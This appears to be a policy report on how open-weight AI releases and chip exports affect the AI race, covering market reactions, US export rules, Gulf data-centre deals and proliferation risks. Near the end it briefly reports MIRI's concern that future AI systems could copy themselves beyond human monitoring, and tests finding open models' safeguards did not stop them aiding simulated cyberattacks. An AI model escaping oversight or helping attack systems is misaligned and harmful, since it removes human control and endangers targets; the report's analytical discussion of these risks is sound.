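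Compared with their usual trend, rates on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The rise is less certain, and in some checks Björkegren could not clearly distinguish it from the trend. The difference between open and closed releases was much more certain. A model's strength, how far it was behind the frontier and whether an open model came from China did not explain the difference.

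Several explanations are possible. Investors may expect open releases to bring more economic growth than closed ones, or more risk of extinction. Björkegren also suggests that open models let a wider range of firms invest in developing and using AI, while closed models leave more of that investment to large, cash-rich technology companies. The extra firms might need to borrow, which would push interest rates up. This would fit the critics' claim that releases bring in more competitors, but many of the borrowers could be ordinary businesses that want to use AI and don't plan to build AGI.

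The releases may not have caused the movements in interest rates. Attributing the movements to them assumes that release dates are unrelated to anything else that moves rates, and 47 releases is a small sample. Share prices were even noisier. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia and several other large technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but many of the differences were not statistically significant.

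### Markets and developers after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost a record $589 billion of its market value in a day, and press reports blamed the release. Investors seem to have expected much what the pricing model predicts, that if a cheap open model could nearly match the best closed ones, American companies would earn less from their lead and buy fewer chips to extend it. But *Nasdaq sinks 2%, Asian stocks drop on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (Towfighi and Isidore, 2026) reports that American share prices soon recovered and technology companies kept spending on data centres.

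R1 did not stop the investment, but we can't tell from total spending whether R1 reduced or increased it. Even if spending rose, it may have risen less than it would have without R1. It may also have risen more, if companies were trying to get away from a closer rival.

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 in July 2026 had a similar effect on share prices. On Friday 17 July, Taiwan's main index closed down more than 6 percent, Japanese markets fell 4 percent and America's technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 2 percent soon after it opened. Other news that week could also have moved prices. Oil had risen after American attacks in Iran, which revived fears of inflation, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had reportedly delayed an important AI model. Investors had also been worrying for weeks that technology shares were overpriced.

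Some of the steepest share-price falls were among other Chinese developers. Z.AI's shares dropped 30 percent and MiniMax's 16 percent, as The Business Times' *Chinese startup Moonshot’s powerful new AI model closes gap with US rivals* reports. An open-weight release can evidently threaten the developer's closest competitors as much as the leaders. Z.AI also releases open-weight models, so the fall in its shares suggests that investors expect the best open-weight model to take business from the others.

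AI model prices fell over the next few weeks. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its smallest GPT-5.6 model, by 80 percent and that of the mid-sized Terra by 20 percent, but kept the price of its flagship, Sol, the same. CNA's *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* describes pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.2. The pricing model would predict this pattern, with the largest cuts where open models are closest to OpenAI's and the smallest where OpenAI still has a clear lead.

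OpenAI instead attributed the price cuts to its models becoming cheaper to run. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* reports that Sol improved OpenAI's software enough to cut running costs by 20 percent, and that another change made the models produce text more than 15 percent faster. Together these might reduce the cost of each answer by around 30 percent. That is enough to cover the price cut to Terra but not the one to Luna, so unless OpenAI had made other savings, it was probably accepting a lower profit on Luna. This could have been a response to Chinese models, to American rivals such as Microsoft, which was promoting its own cheaper models, or to customers complaining about their bills.

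More cuts followed in August, according to *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026; roughly, "Chinese AI raises prices, American AI cuts them"), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. OpenAI reduced the price of Sol for three months, by a fifth for the text customers send and a third for the text they get back. Google priced a new model at half the rate of the one it replaced. Anthropic cancelled a 50 percent increase planned for its mid-range Claude Sonnet 5, saying it wanted stable costs for businesses that had built on the model. The commentary attributes these changes largely to cheap Chinese models, but the timing alone can't establish that.

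Open-weight models were also becoming more expensive to use. Moonshot charged about as much for Kimi K3 as Anthropic did for its Sonnet models, and Huxiu reports that the price of output text rose more than 3.5 times from K3's predecessor. Within days Moonshot had so many customers that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions. Anyone may download K3, but few customers have the chips to run it, so closed companies face less pressure on prices than they would from a model that was free to use.

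Lower prices do not necessarily reduce investment. If customers respond to the 80 percent cut by using Luna more than five times as much, OpenAI will earn more from it than before, though it will also need more chips. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Big Technology that anything that makes AI cheaper will increase demand for the computing power to run it. *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (Liu, 2026) reports that financial analysts also expected that demand to keep rising after K3. Chips bought to serve customers can later be used for research, so growing demand could help pay for the race even as companies earn less per answer. But CNA reports that analysts were concerned lower prices would strain the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic just before they sold shares to the public.

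Rival launches are even harder to interpret. Alibaba hinted within days of K3's debut that it would soon publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, but a large model takes months to build, so Alibaba must have started well before the K3 announcement. At most, K3 could have changed when Alibaba released the model and how long it spent on final testing. Thinking Machines, an American company, published its own large open-weight model in the week of the K3 announcement, and it must also have started long before.

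To find out whether a release made a rival less careful, investigators would need to compare the tests the rival planned before the release with the tests it ran afterwards, because share prices and launch dates don't show how carefully a company tests its models.

An open-weight release could also add to the pressure to race by influencing government policy. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, suggested that K3 and other open-weight models might make American officials question whether to slow down OpenAI and Anthropic by reviewing their models before release. In that case, an open-weight release could weaken safety checks at the leading companies even if it gave them no commercial reason to hurry.

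## What do exports of chips and full AI packages add to the competition?

A newcomer that has downloaded a good model still needs a lot of computing power to train a better one, and exports can supply it. Whether those exports create a new competitor depends mostly on how many chips the buyer gets and who decides how to use them.

### Why compute matters more when models are shared

Suppose two companies start from the same open-weight model and know the same methods, but one has ten times as many chips. That company can train a much larger successor, or test ten ideas in the time its rival needs to test one. It can also get better work out of the model they share, because the newest reasoning models become more capable when they have more compute to spend on a task, as Anthropic explained in its July 2025 response to the AI Action Plan. This fits Bostrom's point that developers who share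 their methods differ mainly in computing power and data.

A chip that is training a model for one company can't train one for another, whereas any number of companies can use an open-weight model at once. Any hour a chip sits idle is lost, and the chip falls behind as newer ones appear. Nvidia's H200, the subject of a long dispute over sales to China, is already two generations behind the company's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A government that cuts off a buyer's chip supply can't undo the training the buyer has already done, but the buyer will find it harder to keep up.

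When chips are scarce, exports also affect the leading companies. In November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that new export limits would not reduce the company's revenue because it had a backlog of orders for its newest chips (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). In such a market, a chip sold abroad is one that some American company has to wait for, so exports shrink the leaders' advantage by leaving them with fewer chips as well as by supplying their followers.

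### Who can train a model with each kind of export

The four main ways to export computing power or its products differ in who could use them to train a frontier model.

| Export | Who controls the chips | Who could train a frontier model | How the seller could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The buyer | The buyer, if it has enough chips and skilled staff | Refuse to sell more |
| American-run data centre abroad | The American operator | The operator, and any customer that rents enough of the chips | Turn customers away |
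| Remote compute | The company that rents it out | The customer, until the contract ends | End the contract |
| Access to a hosted model | The developer or its cloud provider | Only the developer | Close the account |

For a company that wants to train a model, renting remote compute is nearly as useful as owning chips, because training takes only months and the company keeps the weights when the contract ends.

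Access to a hosted model gives the buyer much less. In November 2026 ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, agreed to use an OpenAI platform to coordinate its production and trading. ADNOC expects plans that used to take months to take hours, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026), a Polish-language report. The platform is useful to ADNOC, but it doesn't help the company train a model.

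A full-stack package can use any of these arrangements. Even an American operator keeps control only as long as the host country allows it, because the government could take over a data centre on its territory.

### American chip rules since 2025

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, on terms that varied by country group, and controlled exports of some models' weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

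US policy on chip sales to China changed several times. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with earlier limits. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences to export it, and Nvidia recorded a $5.5 billion charge. By July the administration had decided to allow H20 sales. In December Trump said that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, a much more capable chip.

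The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the terms in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- Shipments to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers for use at home.
- The sales could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- An independent tester in the United States had to check the chips, and the buyer had to screen its own customers.
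- The chips had to pass through the United States, where the government charged a 25 percent tariff.

After that, the main obstacle was the Chinese government. By May 2026 the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s, apparently per company, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. In November unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import approval, and that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this family to China.

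There are few official figures for these sales. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October for all its Hopper chips, including the H200. That seems too little to account for the estimated 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Based on prices reported by CNA, an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in mainland China in late 2025, or $37,500 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips, and at half that price, fewer than 130,000. Unless the estimate of 600,000 is too high, most of the stockpile must be chips that Nvidia did not count as sold to China that quarter.

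Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In 2023 BIS banned chip exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but it did not say whether the ban covered renting out the chips' computing power.

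In November 2026, Commerce issued a rule against such rentals that closes much of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China or other restricted countries. TechCrunch calculated that this amount equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the operator starts using them to serve such companies. Katten adds that it covers customers who train models on a restricted company's behalf. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States.

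The rule's legal basis is open to dispute. BIS now says that these rentals have been illegal since 2023. But the law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it clearer authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it by early November.

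### How much training a shipment allows

Take the 10,000 H200s that several Chinese companies had each reportedly obtained. Their training compute can be estimated in four steps:

1. BIS rates a chip by its "total processing performance", which is its top speed in trillions of calculations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The threshold of 12 million points equals about 750 H200s, so one H200 has about 16,000 points. With 16-bit numbers, that means 1,000 trillion calculations a second, or 10¹⁵.
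2. Together, 10,000 chips can do 10¹⁹ calculations a second at most.
3. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. If they average 40 percent of their top speed, the total is 4 × 10¹⁸ a second.
4. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips can do about 31 × 10²⁴ calculations (FLOP) in that time.

Epoch speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took 66 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that is right, one of these companies could do nearly half of that training in 90 days and all of it in a little over six months. It could repeat the original training of DeepSeek-V3, which Epoch estimates took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in about ten days.

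The next table uses the same method for other quantities. Each of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the GB300, counts as 2.5 H200s, which is roughly the ratio of their top speeds with 16-bit numbers.

| Chips | Compute in 90 days (10²⁴ FLOP) | Compared with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 750 H200s, the threshold in the November rule | 2.3 | 4% |
| 10,000 H200s, one large Chinese internet company | 31 | 47% |
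| 35,000 GB300s, the most that Commerce approved for each of two Gulf companies | 270 | 4 times |
| 600,000 H200s, the reported stockpile in Hong Kong | 1,900 | 28 times |

These figures assume that every chip works nonstop on a single training run for 90 days. That is the least realistic assumption, because companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, and nobody could easily connect 600,000 chips for one job. If the chips averaged 30 percent of their top speed instead of 40, every figure would fall by a quarter. Training with 8-bit numbers could nearly double the figures. Frontier models released after GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, may have used more compute than it did.

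The threshold looks low enough to stop a company from training a frontier model, but not from adapting an open-weight one. A company with 750 H200s would need about seven years to match GPT-5's training. But on Epoch's figures, the extra training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into the May 2025 version of R1 took only about 0.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same chips could do that in four weeks. Published weights therefore make a small amount of rented compute much more useful.

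### What the Gulf agreements provide

The largest American AI projects outside the United States are in the Persian Gulf. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States announced a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42, an Emirati AI company, is to build the campus and run it with American partners. The two governments reserved the compute for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and promised to tighten checks on customers, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

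Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company G42. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

Little of this capacity is in use yet. The first part of the campus, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. In October an executive at a state AI company said work on the site had never stopped, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes the 200 megawatts as almost finished. The same month, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its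 biggest test yet* (2026) said it was unclear how far the work had progressed. The other 4 gigawatts were still only planned.

Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and Iran later named Stargate as a possible target. In response, Emirati officials are considering a network of smaller sites, some underground. Spreading out the chips would make them harder to destroy but less suitable for training one large model, which works best when the chips are close together.

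Saudi Arabia is expanding its AI infrastructure through Humain, a company the state controls through its Public Investment Fund. In October 2026 Humain added 84 megawatts of AI computing capacity to its plans with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The following month it signed financing deals worth $667 million (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026).

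The chips that Gulf companies buy for themselves matter more to the critics' argument than the far larger capacity reserved for American companies. In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling, 35,000 would use 70 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the campus's planned capacity. On the assumptions above, they could still do four times as much training in 90 days as GPT-5 needed.

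That gives two state-backed companies enough compute, in theory, to attempt a frontier model. They would also need experienced researchers and good data, and they may prefer to use the chips to serve customers. Commerce attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the approvals, but in its announcement it did not specify them or say whether the companies may train frontier models. Banning them from doing so would address much of the critics' objection, if American officials could check how the companies used the chips.

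### Does dependence stop buyers from competing?

Supporters of exports argue that relying on American chips gives a country a reason to cooperate with the United States, and the UAE agreement is their best evidence. The Emirati government accepted limits on its dealings with China to get the chips, and it will need American approval again when it wants newer ones.

They also argue that export revenue pays for American research. China once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). If Nvidia regained that market, it could spend more on designing its next chips. But if it already has more orders than it can fill, selling to China mainly changes who gets the chips. The argument is stronger for older chips that American customers no longer want, as long as making them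 doesn't take factory capacity from newer ones.

A third argument is that refusing to sell helps rival suppliers. After the first American restrictions in 2022, Chinese companies worked harder on their own chips, and Huawei made significant progress. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials seem to have concluded that selling the H200 but holding back newer chips could slow China's drive for chip independence without giving up the American lead. Nvidia has warned investors that Chinese chipmakers could eventually disrupt the structure of the global AI industry.

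Anthropic rejected this reasoning when it opposed H20 sales in July 2025. It accepted that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20. But no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. This speed limits how much compute a model can use while it works on an answer. Huawei also struggled to make enough chips. Anthropic concluded that selling the H20 would relieve a "major shortage" in China and would not divert the Chinese Communist Party from pursuing self-reliance.

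Later events support both claims. The unofficial price of an H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in the year to October 2026, CNA reports, which suggests that Chinese companies were still short of chips. Some customers had to wait up to six months for the large servers needed to run frontier models on Chinese chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Yet Beijing held back most of the H200s that the United States was willing to sell.

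Beijing reportedly told companies in July that they could have a limited number of H200s for training, and wanted them to favour Chinese chips for running models. This policy would let them use American chips where those are hardest to replace, while keeping a large market for Chinese suppliers. If it succeeds, American sales will help China's AI developers now without making China dependent for long. But new restrictions might not be harmless, since Washington's earlier supply cutoffs may be why Beijing wants self-reliance so badly. Nvidia and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia profits from the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that would use the chips.

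Friendly countries may also dislike dependence, and some respond with "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centres under their own control. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that American full-stack exports would tie other countries to American suppliers, as offices came to depend on Microsoft's software. The European Union, India, Canada and Brazil were already trying to reduce their reliance on both American and Chinese technology, and open-weight models help them do so.

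Using leverage may strengthen this reaction. When the United States suddenly required licences for chips going to Brazil and Malaysia, every other customer had reason to wonder whether its own supply was safe. A country might then pay for a domestic alternative it would not otherwise have wanted.

Few such projects are likely to reach the frontier soon. Chatham House cites an estimate that the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", together with France's more ambitious projects, will provide perhaps 2 percent of the world's compute once they open in 2027. The United States had about three-quarters of AI supercomputer performance in 2025. Several countries may end up with capable models but remain too far behind to put much pressure on the leaders, unless they pool their chips or the leaders slow down.

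### Diversion and the accusation against Moonshot

Export rules affect the race only if chips stay with the customers the government approved. Diversion means giving someone else the chips or access to them, such as by smuggling chips into China or by using a company elsewhere to buy chips that a Chinese customer uses remotely.

According to Chatham House, the *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia processors had reached China in three months despite export controls. A *New York Times* investigation examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips and allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or sent them on to China. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that Nvidia denied Megaspeed had any ties to China and that American officials were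 investigating.

The accusation against Moonshot matters more for the race, because Moonshot makes some of the best open-weight models. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote on X that the company had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, probably to train its models. Moonshot did not comment at the time, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026), and no later response is known.

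*The Information*, a technology publication, supported part of this account a week later. Citing unnamed people, it reported that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells, and had combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because neither had enough. If that is right, Moonshot did use restricted chips, but it rented them from cloud companies, whereas Kratsios alleged that it had acquired the servers. Buying the servers would have broken the rules more clearly than renting time on them, which BIS had not yet expressly banned.

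There is firmer evidence for a smaller claim. Bloomberg found filings with regulators in Beijing showing that Moonshot signed contracts in August 2026 to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, which are also Blackwells (The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*). At the usual eight chips a server, that is 256 chips, which in 90 days could do about 3 percent of the computation used to train GPT-5. Moonshot signed the contracts after K3's release, so they can't show how it trained the model.

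Moonshot apparently wanted far more. Four unnamed people told CNBC that it had tried to rent Blackwell chips in European data centres, and one mentioned clusters of 8,000 or more. In 90 days, 8,000 Blackwells could do nearly as much training as GPT-5 needed. Two of the four said that Moonshot mainly wanted the chips to serve its users, while a third said it was also interested in training. None said that Moonshot had reached a deal.

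There is good evidence that Moonshot rented some advanced chips, but the claim that it used them to train K3 depends on an official's statement and unnamed sources. Proof would probably require data-centre records or chips that can report their location.

Even leaky export controls can slow a competitor by making chips more expensive. The contracts valued each server at 13.5 million yuan, about four and a half times the American price. At that price, a Chinese company gets less than a quarter as many chips as an American company for the same money.

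## Why do critics fear many holders of capable AI?

Critics think that each new company or state with the weights of a capable model and enough chips adds to the danger, even if it isn't trying to win a race. Any of these holders could misuse its AI or handle it carelessly. Many could be running versions of the same flawed model. And if the world decided to stop building more powerful AI, every holder would have to comply for the halt to work.

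### One careless holder is enough

Suppose five developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of going ahead with a dangerous system without adequate safeguards. The chance that all five hold back is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 23 percent. With twenty equally careful developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

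Real developers are not independent, because they follow the same research and react to the same events. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an international crisis, in which each developer has a 32 percent chance of going ahead. Otherwise, each has a 2 percent chance. Each developer's average chance is still 5 percent, but the chance that at least one goes ahead is lower than if they were independent, as the middle column shows.

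| Developers | Independent choices | Choices affected by the same crisis | Everyone makes the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 17% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 5% |

When developers' choices are linked, several are more likely to go ahead at once. In a crisis, an average of about six of the twenty would go ahead.

Unequal ability also lowers the risk. If only three of the twenty have the chips and skill to build a dangerous system, the chance that one of them goes ahead is 14 percent. Companies that start from published weights will mostly be behind the leaders, so at first few of them will be able to do much harm. But more will be able to as chips and methods improve.

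The risk also depends on how careful the newcomers are. A sixth developer as careful as the first five raises the chance that at least one goes ahead from 23 to 26 percent, but a sixth with a 50 percent chance of going ahead raises it to 61 percent. A government that licenses chip exports can try to keep out careless buyers, but a developer that publishes weights can't choose who downloads them.

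Nobody knows the real probabilities, so these figures don't show that the danger is large. They also assume that each developer makes the choice only once. If five developers each make it once for each of four generations of models, there are twenty chances for something to go wrong, and the risk is again 64 percent.

### When every holder means well

A developer that goes ahead need not be reckless or selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which each member can take an action that affects everyone. Each wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm, but can only estimate its value. If the action is harmful, the member who most overestimates its value may take it anyway, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates it enough to act. Bostrom, Douglas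 and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

In their example, the action's true value is −1, and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the action is good. The chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *p* is that 16 percent. This is about 50 percent for four people and 97 percent for twenty, even though nobody is biased.

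Publishing weights fits this model well. If ten developers have AI systems with the same dangerous ability and nine keep theirs closed, the tenth can still give that ability to everyone by publishing its weights.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share what they know, take a vote or defer to an institution. In a group of five, there is a 3 percent chance that a majority makes the mistake and a 58 percent chance that at least one person does. People who can't consult one another can each demand a larger expected benefit before acting. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise argues that the curse does not affect all agents, because those who allow for their own fallibility will be more cautious. Such caution doesn't help with a holder who ignores the problem.

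Acting alone has often turned out well. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. History is also a poor guide to actions that could cause a catastrophe, because societies survived the mistakes in the historical record.

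### Deliberate misuse

Few organisations can train a frontier model, but a great many people can download one. If a million people had a model that could help with a mass-casualty attack, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of carrying one out, the chance of at least one attack would be 63 percent. The real chance depends on how many people both want to carry out an attack and are able to, and a model mainly affects their ability.

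In a submission to the US Commerce Department, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) explained that a model could tailor information to the user and combine it in ways that a search engine can't. It could also carry out parts of a cyberattack or disinformation campaign, so the attacker would need fewer people.

Defenders can use the same models, but attack may be easier than defence. Bostrom imagines a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to protect against. In a world with many independent powers, he would expect someone to release it eventually, whether by accident, for blackmail or in a war. Zhang notes that in cybersecurity, a defender must guard every way in, while an attacker needs only one. Defenders also need reliable tools, and AI isn't yet reliable enough to be trusted with the systems that attackers are most likely to target. According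 to Zhang, early polling suggests that many experts expect attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term.

### What tests of open-weight models have found

Government institutes tested several open-weight models in 2026, mainly for their ability to hack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model Anthropic had released four months earlier. Kimi K3 did better. TechInformed reports that UK AISI and CAISI found it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial network access.

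On average, K3 got about halfway through the 32-step simulated attack, while one of the two best closed models finished it in six of ten attempts and the other in seven. K3 also failed at the hardest levels of a test in which models try to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with either kind of task. So there is good evidence that an open-weight model can help attack a small company, but these results don't show that one could disable a country's infrastructure.

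The evidence on biological weapons is less reassuring. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b in 2025, the best models, open and closed, scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of how human experts would score on practical laboratory questions. According to Zhang, OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing the model could add new biological capabilities to those already available. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. But making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

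In February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 could help a moderately well-funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Four months later, GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, though this doesn't prove that it was as good at biology. Anthropic can at least monitor how people use Opus 4.6, whereas the developer of an open-weight model like GLM-5.2 can't monitor copies that people run themselves.

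None of these tests shows that an open-weight model could cause a catastrophe, though they can't rule it out. They also concern misuse, so they provide little evidence about loss of control. In 2024 MIRI thought existing models were probably not powerful enough to escape human control. It feared future ones would be safe only under heavy security, which might prevent a system from copying itself to somewhere nobody could monitor it. A large developer might manage that level of security, but many smaller ones would not.

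### Many copies of one flaw

Suppose a thousand organisations use AI systems, and each system has a 1 percent chance of a dangerous flaw. If the organisations developed their systems separately, about ten systems would be flawed, and the rest might help contain them. If they all adapted the same published model, the average number of flawed systems would still be ten, but there could be a 1 percent chance that all thousand had the flaw and might fail at once.

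A popular closed model also exposes many users to the same flaw, though its developer can fix it for all of them. Adapting an open-weight model might remove a flaw or add a different one, so its copies need not all fail together. Bostrom thinks the effect of openness on diversity is unclear, since it allows more developers to build AI but makes their systems more alike.

Systems that don't share a flaw can still cause trouble by interacting in unexpected ways. Bostrom's example is the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which fairly simple trading programs helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. More capable systems might cause trouble by interacting in ways that nobody has thought to test.

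### A pause that has to bind everyone

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When a plan needs everyone to take part, a single member who misjudges it can ruin it by refusing to join. Large groups can still cooperate. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop combining DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the safety of the research, and the moratorium held until they met the following February. But a pause in AI would have to bind rival companies and states, perhaps for decades.

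Bostrom's worry that a developer with close rivals can't pause without losing its lead applies to countries too. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of MIRI estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore propose a treaty, led by the United States and China and intended to cover every country, that would prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it was safe to do so.

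The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have to find existing chips and track new ones.

Exports would give those inspectors more to do. Commerce approved 35,000 GB300s for each of two Gulf companies. Because an H100 calculates about as fast as an H200, each company's share equals about 87,500 H100s, enough for almost 5,500 clusters of the largest size the treaty would leave unmonitored. But inspectors may find chips harder to trace if a country can't buy American ones and makes its own.

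Published weights could make a treaty on dangerous AI harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards a treaty would have to control who runs the model as well as who trains new ones. If its weights were already public, inspectors might have to check any computer powerful enough to run it. A limit on training compute would also fail if inspectors counted only the compute added to an existing model. On Epoch's figures, turning DeepSeek-V3 into a much stronger model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP of extra training, though the total, including V3's original training, was about four times that.

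The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has also been falling by a factor of three each year. If this continued, a result that took 16 chips today would take less than one chip in three years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on better training methods, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Otherwise home computers might eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor them or should want to.

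### A halt or American leadership

MIRI wants a halt because it thinks an AI far more capable than people would endanger everyone, whoever built it. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. MIRI's advice to the government is more flexible. Its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* recommended coordinating with China and restricting dangerous proliferation, but also keeping America's technological lead. Its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* supported the Biden-era export controls, partly because they could help with a coordinated pause.

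The AI Futures Project is closer to MIRI than to the groups that put American leadership first. Its blog published Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post that most of its staff "tentatively agree" with. Marsh wants the United States and China to agree to slow down, and he thinks such an agreement will become harder to verify as the number of chips grows and China makes more of its own. His second choice is for the American government to build a lead of at least a year and use that time for safety research. He is unsure about export controls, because a longer lead leaves more time for safety but could make the American government less willing to make a deal.

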